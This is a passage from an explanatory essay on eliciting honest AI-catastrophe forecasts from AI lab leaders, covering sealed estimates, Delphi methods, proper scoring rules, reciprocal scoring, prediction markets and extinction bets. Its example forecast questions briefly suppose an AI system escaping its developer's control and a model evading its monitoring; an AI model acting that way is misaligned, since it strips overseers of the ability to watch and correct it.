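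Publishing the evidence behind the estimates would also prevent a lasting cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier choices with people who see the information behind them. In the second group, enough contrary evidence eventually changes everyone's mind. Lab leaders could get some of this benefit by explaining their reasons in detail, but their most useful evidence probably comes from confidential tests of unreleased models.

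### What the leaders already know about each other

Sealing hides only the other answers in the current round, and the leaders already know one another's past estimates. In the reputation model described earlier, forecasters who report at the same time still adjust their estimates towards the consensus.

In the example of the two leaders, sealing helps only if the belief they both start with is weaker than one leader's private evidence. If it is stronger, both leaders say yes whatever they know. For instance, if everyone had started out thinking a break-in 75% likely, contrary evidence would have lowered the second leader's estimate only to 56%, and saying yes would still have been better for his reputation even if he had heard nothing from the first leader.

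### The Estimize experiment

The best evidence on sealing comes from forecasts of company profits. Estimize is a website where financial analysts, students and other volunteers predict companies' earnings per share. Until 2015, users could see the site's current average and everyone else's forecasts before making their own. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) compared users who had looked at this information with users who had not. Those who looked made slightly better forecasts individually, but the average forecast of those who had not looked was closer to the actual earnings in 59% of 2,127 cases.

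People who know little may be the most likely to look at others' forecasts, so Da and Huang persuaded the company to run an experiment in the second and third quarters of 2015. For some stocks, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen visitors. They matched each of these blind forecasts with one made within 24 hours of it by a user who could see other users' forecasts. The two groups had similar track records, and about 27% of each were professionals.

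The blind average was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of 103 cases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, but an ordinary sign test gives about 0.02. That is still reasonable evidence that hiding the forecasts helped, though much weaker than the reported p-value implies.

The individual blind forecasts were again slightly worse, by about a fifth of a cent per share. An average can improve while the forecasts in it get worse because

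squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

where diversity is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their mean. Suppose the true figure is 10 and two people independently guess 6 and 16. Their average, 11, is off by 1. If they had seen each other's guesses and said 11 and 13, both would have been closer to the truth, but their average would have been off by 2. On Estimize, the forecasts of people who could see the page were about 11% less spread out than the blind ones.

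In November 2015 the company began hiding other users' forecasts from each user until they had made their own. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) quotes the company's blog as calling the blind data "unequivocally better". Over the following year, the site's average beat the Wall Street consensus 64% of the time, up from 57% before the experiment. The improvement was largest for stocks with ten forecasts or fewer, from 55% to 64%, which is encouraging for a group as small as the lab leaders. But the experiment compared two periods without random assignment, so other changes on the site may have contributed to the improvement.

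The blind users in the experiment could still see the Wall Street consensus, just as a lab leader in a sealed round would remember what his rivals had said last year. Hiding the newer forecasts helped anyway. The consensus influenced blind and sighted users equally, which fits the view that sealing estimates doesn't reduce the influence of a number everyone already knows.

Da and Huang also measured influence by tracking whose forecasts other users looked at. People followed the most-viewed users more closely, although a user's past accuracy did not affect his influence. Early mistakes by influential users tended to remain in the final average. The lab leader with the largest audience could have a similar effect if he spoke first, whether or not he knew more than the others.

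Small groups may behave differently. When fewer than 15 people forecast a company's earnings, their forecasts sometimes varied more if they could see the others' than if they couldn't. The site rewarded users for beating Wall Street, and Da and Huang suspect that those with few competitors deliberately moved away from the crowd to win. In a group of six or seven leaders, a sealed round might therefore prevent exaggeration as much as herding, and could bring their answers closer together.

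The formula about diversity holds for any quantity, but nobody could check whether the average of sealed extinction estimates was more accurate than the average of open ones. Estimize users may know different things about a company because some work there and others buy its products. Lab leaders rely on more of the same evidence than Estimize users do, so their errors would cancel out less.

Seeing other people's answers may sometimes help. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes a split between researchers who think these answers give participants a sensible starting point and researchers who worry about herding. Da and Huang themselves note that if the best-informed person speaks first, the rest may do well to follow. If one company has run a test that its rivals have not, the rivals' leaders ought to change their estimates when they hear the result, but a single sealed round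 would prevent them from doing so.

### Private estimates before discussion

The Delphi method, which RAND Corporation researchers developed in the 1950s, adds more rounds so people can learn from each other. Participants answer privately and give their reasons. The organiser then shows everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and the participants answer again. Federal Reserve officials do something similar when they submit projections before a meeting and revise them during it.

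*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. For each kind of risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous explanations, and could change their own answers. The forms already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

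After three rounds, the experts still disagreed about catastrophe. Their typical expectations of harm were similar, but they differed sharply about the probability of the worst outcomes. Either the group had put little pressure on dissenters, or the explanations contained too little evidence to persuade anyone.

Experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and a 12% chance if they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The organisers deliberately kept that description short, and concede that experts may have imagined different policies or focused on one kind of harm and neglected others.

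The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of Delphi that includes a real discussion. Participants look into a question and privately give a first estimate. They then compare answers and discuss the differences, which often arise because they have read the question differently or know of different evidence. Each participant then privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically, so the group never has to agree on a number.

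Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. They ask experts to estimate the factors that determine the damage rather than the total: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds and the cost of a successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor, and a simulation combines these into a distribution of possible losses.

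Splitting the question into steps could make leaders rely less on their old statements. One leader might put the chance that AI systems become powerful enough to threaten humanity by 2035 at 80%, the chance that people then lose control of them at 25%, and the chance that most people die as a result at 50%. Another might answer 50%, 20% and 100%. Both imply a 10% chance of catastrophe, but they disagree about every step. Newspapers have published many overall estimates but few for the separate steps, so leaders have less of a consensus to copy. A leader who wants to defend his public figure could still choose answers that multiply to it.

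Neither method guarantees good estimates. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list how to question experts as one of the field's unsolved problems and note that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from them.

### Whether a second round restores conformity

Once leaders have seen each other's answers, they can herd again. For 13 stocks in Da and Huang's pilot experiment, users who had forecast blind could revise their forecasts immediately after the site showed them everyone else's. The blind average was more accurate for ten stocks, the revised average for two, and they tied on one. But most of the differences were tiny, and the revised forecasts did much better on one company, Gilead, so the average error across all 13 stocks was about 23 cents a share for both.

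A leader who moves from 5% to 12% after seeing that his rivals' estimates average 15% may have learned something, or he may just dislike standing out. To help tell which, the organiser could ask everyone who revises an estimate to name the argument or evidence that changed his mind, and treat unexplained moves towards the middle with suspicion.

An organiser can sometimes rule out conformity from the numbers. The five leaders in the earlier example each have independent evidence pointing to 50%, but report 25% because they also give weight to a public consensus of 10%. If the second round shows them that all five found alarming evidence separately, they should raise their estimates to about 41%. People who merely conform move towards the group's average, which here is 25%, so conformity wouldn't explain the rise, and the organiser would have good reason to prefer the second answers.

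Publishing both rounds is better than choosing one in advance, because the first shows what the leaders thought before they saw the other answers and the second includes what they learned from each other. But expecting a second round can change the answers leaders give in the first. A leader who wants to influence his rivals might start with an extreme number, much as Fed officials without a vote seem to have done with their inflation forecasts. Another might put little work into an answer that he can correct later. And if names are attached to the first answers, leaders may stick to them to avoid looking inconsistent. Withholding names until the second round is over would help somewhat, though in a group this small the leaders could often recognise each other from the reasons they gave.

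## Forecasts scored against outcomes

Sealing forecasts keeps leaders from copying one another within a round, but it gives them no reason to be accurate. An organiser can give them one by recording each forecast and scoring it once the outcome is known. The score has to come from a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe.

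### The Brier score

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A leader who says 25% gets 0.5625 if the event happens and 0.0625 if it doesn't.

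If he believes 25% and reports r, his expected penalty is

0.25(1 − r)² + 0.75r² = 0.1875 + (r − 0.25)²

The last term is zero only when r is 25%, so he minimizes his expected penalty, at 0.1875, by reporting his real estimate. Reporting 10% instead raises his expected penalty by 0.0225, to 0.21.

A loss this small is unlikely to outweigh a large reputational gain. Suppose the organiser pays the leader $1 million minus the penalty times $1 million. A leader who believes 25% but says 10% then loses $22,500 on average. If he owns shares worth $5 billion and thinks that saying 25% instead of 10% would lower their price by 0.1%, he expects honesty to cost him $5 million. The organiser would have to raise the stake above $222 million for him to expect more money from answering honestly.

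Shading an estimate slightly costs a leader almost nothing, because the loss grows with the square of the distance between his report and his real estimate. With $1 million at stake, shading by one point costs $100. If each point he takes off is worth $3,000 to him elsewhere, a leader whose real estimate is 25% does best to report 10%. Multiplying the stake by ten reduces the shading from 15 points to 1.5 but doesn't eliminate it. A published score might influence a leader more than money would, since investors and regulators would see it too.

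The Brier score is especially weak at discouraging misreporting of rare events. A leader who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to their expected penalty, which is 0.4% of what they would add by reporting 10% when they believe 25%. Under the other common proper rule, the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With this rule, the first misreport adds about 15% as much as the second.

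Neither rule stops an information cascade. If a leader thinks his rivals know more than he does, he improves his expected score by moving towards their answers. An organiser who wants to learn what each leader knows would still have to seal the forecasts before scoring them.

### Why nobody can score extinction

The main objection to scoring lab leaders is that nobody can score a forecast of extinction, and lesser catastrophes are too rare to separate good forecasters from bad ones. If this is right, scoring gives leaders no reason to be honest about catastrophe and doesn't help the public tell whose estimate to trust.

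Scoring rules encourage leaders to understate the risk of extinction. The organiser can score the forecast only if people survive, and the Brier penalty is then r², where r is the reported probability of extinction. A leader who believes the risk is 25% but cares only about his score should therefore report 0%. The logarithmic score creates the same incentive.

Forecasts of catastrophes short of extinction can be scored because people would survive to do it, but there would be few opportunities. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a threshold far below extinction. According to Jackson and colleagues, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If AI had a 5% chance of causing such an event each year, an organiser would wait 20 years on average for the first one.

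The number of outcomes matters because good and bad forecasters usually get similar scores. Suppose an organiser asks a series of independent questions about events that each have a 15% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 15% and another always says 5%. Whenever an event happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 3 to 1. Whenever it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 0.95 to 0.85, or about 1.12 to 1. On average, each question adds

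0.15 × ln(3) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.95) ≈ 0.070

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first forecaster. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so it takes about 43 questions to reach them.

Even 43 questions might not be enough, because 43 is only an average. After 43 questions, there is slightly less than an even chance that the odds have reached 20 to 1, and about a 10% chance that the evidence favours the forecaster who said 5%. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in a chapter on identifying skilled forecasters, mention needing more than 100 questions for reliable scores.

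Questions about AI are also unlikely to be independent, since one breakthrough can settle many of them at once. If the outcomes have an average correlation of 0.1, then by a standard rule of thumb 43 questions carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise that equivalent above ten.

### Proxy questions

Proxy questions resolve within a few years and have some bearing on the chance of catastrophe. Leaders could forecast incidents, such as AI agents breaking into another company's systems. They could also forecast when models will reach a dangerous capability, or whether a safeguard will fail. These events are more common than disasters that kill thousands, so they provide more outcomes to score forecasts against.

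People can forecast some aspects of AI progress reasonably well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites the public to predict benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion, after a similar exercise for 2025. The combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, but it underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters overestimated some benchmark scores and underestimated others. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was 88%, but the actual result was 81%. Forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

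A good record on such questions doesn't necessarily mean good judgement about catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues argue that a benchmark can show that a capability exists but provides little evidence of how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident records often lack detail about what the AI system did, and the portals that track software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI helped to exploit them. Experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper also worried that developers publicise successes and leave out failures.

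Failed safeguards are probably closest to what worries lab leaders, but the companies hold most of the evidence about them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes extinction as a subject with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". An organiser who trusts the leaders with the best short-term scores assumes that their skill carries over to much harder questions, and nobody can check that assumption directly.

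### Linking a proxy to catastrophe

A conditional forecast makes the link between a proxy and a catastrophe explicit. The organiser asks each leader how likely the proxy event is, and how likely a catastrophe would be with and without it. Suppose the event is an AI system escaping its developer's control for at least a week before the end of 2028. A leader gives it a 20% chance. He puts the chance of a later catastrophe at 30% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. His overall estimate is then

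0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 10%

Only the 20% forecast is ever scored. But by giving the other two numbers, he has committed in advance to how far his estimate should move. If a system does escape and he still says 10%, people can ask him why.

It is hard to find a proxy that would change anyone's estimate much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for one in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was about 0.1%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had changed its mind much. Even the best short-term question the researchers found would probably have closed only a small part of the gap.

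Conditional forecasts about policies can also mislead, as *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains with an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths if the government makes masks compulsory, because governments are more likely to do that when many people are dying. A lab leader might likewise give a higher chance of catastrophe if governments halt AI development, since they would probably do so only after something alarming happened. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

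### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters into separate panels and grades each person on how closely their answer matches the other panel's median, so scoring doesn't require knowing the outcome. If everyone expects the other panel to research the question seriously, the best way to predict its answer may be to research the question too.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on 1,284 people they recruited online. The participants answered ten questions about Covid-19, the weather, the stock market and oil prices, all of which resolved at the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. A second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

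The group matching the superforecasters and the group scored against actual outcomes were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure that covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the group matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored against outcomes. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey and consulted similar numbers of sources.

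*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that this experiment was much closer to proxy scoring, which grades people against a trusted substitute for the outcome. The superforecasters had their own prize for accuracy, so predicting them was a fair substitute for predicting the truth. Lab leaders predicting one another would have no such substitute.

In a second test, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters to predict each other's estimates of American Covid-19 deaths under 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their forecasts of the death toll were too low. In August 2020 their combined median for that year was 280,000 deaths, and nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. In an anonymous survey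 afterwards, seven of the 19 who responded admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, with an average difference of about 15%.

A more serious problem for catastrophe estimates is that reciprocal scoring can reward people for guessing the consensus. In the earlier log-odds example, the consensus was 10% and a leader's private evidence pointed to 50%, so his honest estimate was 25%. He expects the other panel's evidence to point to 25% too, but honest members of that panel would combine it with the consensus, so he expects them to report about 16%. If they reason about him in the same way, he should expect them to report 13%, and after another step 11%. The process settles only when everyone reports 10%, regardless of their private evidence.

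Karger and colleagues reach a more favourable result in their own model because they assume forecasters start with no public information about the answer. Without a consensus, a leader's best guess about the other panel is also his best guess about the truth. The paper also cites Waggoner and Chen, who found in 2014 that rewarding two people for giving the same answer leads them to report what both already know.

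Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method also gives forecasters a reason to ignore private information, and their remedy is to use large teams. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding a particular fact, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. Two panels of three lab leaders would be far too small, since each would miss the fact 73% of the time. The chance of a panel missing the results of a company's confidential tests would be close to 100%.

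An organiser could instead grade each leader against the estimate of a panel of proven forecasters who had read his company's confidential test results. His private evidence would then help him predict the panel's estimate, but a panel with that much access could also answer the organiser's question without him.

### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed Bayesian truth serum, a different way of scoring answers without an outcome. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer it. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted.

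Suppose an organiser asks many lab employees whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If 40% say yes when the typical prediction was that 25% would, everyone who said yes earns ln(40/25), or 0.47 points. Those who said no lose 0.22 points, because 60% gave that answer and the typical prediction was 75%. The method doesn't favour the majority view, which is an advantage over reciprocal scoring.

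The scoring rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who privately thinks the danger is high will usually expect that view to be more common than a calmer colleague would. He therefore expects his true answer to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that honest answers are an equilibrium in a large group whose members share initial beliefs about how opinions are distributed.

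The method has had some success with embarrassing questions. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used it in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, published in 2012. They told some respondents that more truthful answers, as judged by the formula, would mean a larger donation to a charity of their choice. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the control group. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2017 study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

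There are too few lab leaders for the formula to work well. With six respondents, one person's answer changes the share who said yes by about 17 percentage points, so each leader can affect their own score by changing their answer. The formula also assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs, which may not be true of lab leaders. And if they expect each other to give calm answers in public, a worried leader is no longer guaranteed a better score for telling the truth. The formula would suit a large survey of lab staff better.

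### Prizes for the best forecaster

Forecasting competitions usually rank people by their scores and give a prize to the winner. Witkowski et al. (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that this undoes the incentive to be honest, because forecasters competing for a prize only want to finish ahead of the others. If their pay depended on their own scores, they would want the best possible average.

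Suppose six leaders all believe that an event has a 25% chance, and the most accurate one wins a prize. If they all report 25%, the winner is drawn at random and each has a 17% chance. A leader who reports 24% while the others stay at 25% wins outright if the event does not happen, which is 75% of the time. Even reporting 26% would raise the leader's chance of winning to 25%. In the reputation model, a larger contest of this kind produces exaggeration. The Covid-19 and weather experiment had the same flaw, since Karger and colleagues gave $100 to the five most accurate people in each scored group.

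Fixed scoring avoids the problem by scoring each leader only on his own forecasts. The organiser pays or publishes each score on a scale announced beforehand. A lottery can also work if each leader's chance of winning rises linearly with his own score. But a newspaper could rank the six published scores, which would give leaders who care about their rank a reason to exaggerate again.

How an organiser presents the scores can also affect honesty. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute introduced a Brier Index in March 2026. It converts Brier scores to an easily understood scale from 0 to 100%, where 100% is perfect foresight and 50% is the result of always answering 50%. No straight-line conversion can match those two points and also put the worst possible Brier score at 0%, but the formula 1 minus the square root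 of the Brier score does. If an organiser applied that formula to each question separately, a leader who believed 25% would get the best expected score by reporting 0%. Such an index is therefore safer for summarising many questions than for rewarding single answers.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the main tournaments on AI risk. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, and used reciprocal scoring for questions that would not resolve for decades. The final median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed the tournament's extinction estimates as guesses.

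By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. This doesn't show that the two groups were equally skilled, because 38 questions is fewer than the 43 in the example above. Recruiting more participants would not have helped much, since everyone was forecasting the same 38 outcomes.

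Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that language models achieved on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
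| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If these three results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. But the same advance in language models produced all three, so the evidence is much weaker. It still slightly favours the experts, who were more worried about extinction.

### The current expert panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked experts to forecast AI progress about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff completed at least one of the first three surveys. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. Narayanan co-wrote the paper despite his doubts about extinction estimates.

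Of the 76 industry experts, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded, so the organisers gave their answers extra weight. Murphy and colleagues treat the heads of the labs as a separate group and compare that group's predictions with the panel's.

Some panel members skip questions because they have inside information. This makes it harder to learn what the labs know, because the people with the most relevant private information don't answer those questions. A chief executive would probably have to skip more of them than his staff do.

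Experts receive about $167 for each survey of five or six questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. Each question has rules for deciding the outcome, and the organisers award prizes for accuracy using proper scoring rules. They also award prizes for the best explanations but keep the criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the judges.

Some questions resolve according to what panel members say later. One asked participants to predict how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030. The original report gave the answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description. The institute corrected the text after readers objected, in the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, that the survey had not asked for a probability. If the organisers of a professional survey can confuse a probability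 with a predicted share of the panel, lab leaders answering quickly might too.

The experts often disagree widely. When asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, the top quarter of experts expected more than half, and the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. With answers this far apart, the experts can't all have been copying one usual figure, though few of them would have known of one for drug sales anyway. The fourth survey was closer to the labs' own work. It asked how the use of AI would affect AI research itself because, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains, some experts believe that this could lead to an explosion in AI capabilities.

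It is too early to judge the panel's forecasts for 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the panel returned for the first time to a question from its first survey, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Murphy and colleagues plan to study whether people who forecast the near future well have different views about the distant future. The result would help show how much weight to give a lab leader's score on proxy questions.

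### Forecasting events that leaders control

Lab leaders differ from most forecasters because they can change the outcome. A chief executive who forecasts when his company will release a model can choose the date. If he says there is a 5% chance that his company will have a serious security failure, his squared-error penalty is 0.0025 if the public never hears of one and 0.9025 if it does. A score meant to encourage honest forecasts would give him a reason to hide the failure. If he says 80%, he scores better if the failure happens, though he presumably has much stronger reasons to prevent it.

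Epoch AI's review shows that forecasters already take this influence into account. Many expected the labs not to report high scores on Cybench, because a model good at hacking would attract scrutiny. The labs were less reluctant than expected, which was one reason the forecasts were too low. Some also expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies train their models to do well on it.

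Asking leaders about the whole industry reduces this conflict, since each company controls only part of the outcome. Outside investigators could decide whether an incident counts, and the organiser could exclude questions that a leader can settle with a single decision. But leaders know most about the companies they control, so excluding every question whose outcome they could influence would lose much of the knowledge that makes them worth asking.

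Some of the influence leaders have on the outcomes they forecast is desirable. A leader who forecasts a security failure and then prevents it should not be penalised for the forecast. The organiser could ask for one forecast that assumes current safeguards and another that allows for planned improvements, though only the second would be scored.

### A commitment a company could make

No lab leader is known to have promised to publish scored forecasts of this kind. A company could promise that, starting in January 2027, its chief executive, chief scientist and head of safety would each forecast 24 events every six months. An outside organiser would write the questions, and the leaders of every participating company would answer the same ones. The table gives four sample questions.

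| Subject | Question | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Will AI agents break into the systems of at least three organisations without permission? | End of 2027 | Independent security investigators |
| Failed safeguard | Will a model at any leading lab evade its monitoring outside a test? | End of 2027 | Auditors with access to the labs' records |
| Capability | Will an AI system complete, at least half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a month? | June 2028 | An outside testing organisation |
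| Serious harm | Will an event that would not have happened without AI kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage? | End of 2029 | A panel of accident investigators |

Each leader would also give two estimates of the chance that AI kills at least half of humanity before the end of 2035, one assuming the serious harm occurs and one assuming it doesn't. The organiser would publish these estimates without scoring them.

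For the scored questions, leaders could publish a cryptographic commitment to their forecasts at the start and reveal the forecasts only after the outcome is known. They would then have less reason to skip a question because of inside information, since most of that information would already be known by the time anyone saw the forecast. If a leader still skipped a question, the organiser could score it as though he had answered 50%. An honest answer never has a worse expected Brier score than an answer of 50%, so he could not improve his expected score by skipping difficult questions.

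The organiser should publish a forecaster's average Brier score only after at least 40 of their forecasts have resolved. The organiser should also report the margin of error, the number of questions the forecaster skipped, and the score they would have got by always forecasting the historical rate of similar events. In the earlier example with 43 questions, the forecaster who says 5% scores only 0.01 worse on average than the one who correctly says 15%, and gets the better score by luck about one time in five.

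At the expert panel's pace, answering 48 questions a year would take each leader a little over six hours. The first average scores could appear in 2029 if most questions resolved within 18 months. Scores should be tracked by person rather than by company, because some leaders may have changed companies by then.

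## Prediction markets and personal bets

Prediction markets and bets also reward accurate forecasts, but people risk their own money and decide how much to stake, so someone with strong evidence can bet more. But nobody could collect on an ordinary bet that humanity will go extinct, and US rules restrict many bets on smaller disasters.

### From a price to a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on whether AI agents will break into a major bank by the end of 2027 costs 20 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% expects the contract to pay 30 cents on average, so she buys. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two balance. People usually read the resulting price as the traders' combined probability.

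The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates prediction markets in the United States. In *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposal for new rules, the agency argues that market prices may measure the strength of people's beliefs better than surveys do, because traders back their beliefs with money.

But a price equals a probability only if a dollar is worth the same to traders whether or not the event happens. If a dollar would be worth w times as much to a trader after the event, and she thinks the event has probability p, the most she will pay for a contract is

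price = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

When w is 1, the price is p. For extinction, w is 0 because the winner can't spend the money, so the price is zero whatever p is. A trader who is 90% sure that AI will kill everyone would pay nothing for the contract, and she would sell it for a cent, since she would owe the dollar only if nobody were left to claim it.

In practice there might be no trading. Exchanges usually make sellers deposit enough money to cover the payout. If savings earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar returned in nine years is worth about 70 cents today. Unless the exchange paid interest on deposits, sellers would want about 30 cents for a contract on extinction by the end of 2035, and nobody who cared only about the payout would pay that. Any trades would come from people betting for fun or publicity, or hoping to resell to someone more frightened.

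Traders can collect after smaller disasters, but the market price may still misstate the probability. A disaster that made traders poorer would make each dollar more valuable to them, while one that damaged the banks might leave winners unpaid. For a contract that promises $1 if the disaster happens, a trader who puts the chance at 10% would pay 18 cents if that promised dollar were worth twice as much to them as a dollar without the disaster, and 5 cents if it were worth half as much. Markets therefore work best for disasters that leave the economy largely intact.

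Catastrophe bonds work on a similar principle. Investors receive extra interest because they will lose their money if, for example, a hurricane strikes, and the amount of extra interest roughly indicates the risk. The blog Strange Loop Canon half-seriously suggests a version for AI, with separate layers for misuse, biological risk and the collapse of society. The misuse layer might produce a useful price, but the layer for the collapse of society would have much the same problem as a contract on extinction.

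### Paying the worried person first

A bet on extinction can work if the optimist pays the pessimist now and the pessimist repays more later if people survive. The economist Bryan Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the pessimist then has extra money to spend before the end, and the optimist makes a profit if the end doesn't come.

Suppose a sceptic pays a lab leader $100 today. If the leader thinks the chance of extinction before the deadline is p, the fair repayment R is the amount that makes his expected repayment, (1 − p)R, equal to $100:

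R = $100 / (1 − p)

Ignoring interest, the fair repayment on $100 is $111 at a 10% chance of extinction and $133 at 25%. At 2% a year above inflation, $100 grows to about $120 in nine years, which raises the fair repayment at a 10% chance to $133. A leader who promises $133 might therefore put the chance at 25% and ignore interest, or put it at 10% and allow for interest. The sceptic will also ask for more if she doubts that he will repay, and a leader who doesn't intend to repay can promise any amount.

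Even without these complications, a bet shows only an upper or lower limit on someone's estimate. If the leader thinks the chance is 25% and the sceptic thinks it is 1%, both expect to gain from any repayment between $101 and $133. If they settle on $115, observers learn only that the leader's estimate is at least 13%.

A method that the economists Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964 can produce an exact figure. The leader names the largest repayment he would promise. The organiser then draws a repayment at random, and if it is no larger than the leader's limit, the bet goes ahead at that amount. The leader may miss a bet he would like if he sets his limit too low, or have to accept one he wouldn't like if he sets it too high.

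The best-known bet of this kind dates from January 2017. Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky promised to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the published terms, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface (Caplan, 2017).

Doubling the money implies a 50% chance of extinction if one ignores interest. But $100 would double in 13 years at a real interest rate of 5.5%, so Caplan considered the deal mainly a bet that rates would stay below that. At a rate of 2%, the terms favour Yudkowsky if the chance of extinction is above about 35%.

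Yudkowsky may not have believed the chance was that high. In a comment below the announcement, he wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one, and he half-jokingly hoped to use Caplan's luck to keep the world going. The economist Scott Sumner commented that without the public debate, the bet was "really just a loan".

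Greg Colbourn later accepted $250 from Caplan on the same terms. He also made a much larger bet, which his opponent described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn said that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom, while his opponent put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. Their views were so far apart that a wide range of terms would have suited both, so the terms they chose reveal little about either estimate, though a €10,000 bet is better evidence of sincerity than a $100 one.

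### Whether a stake would change a leader's answer

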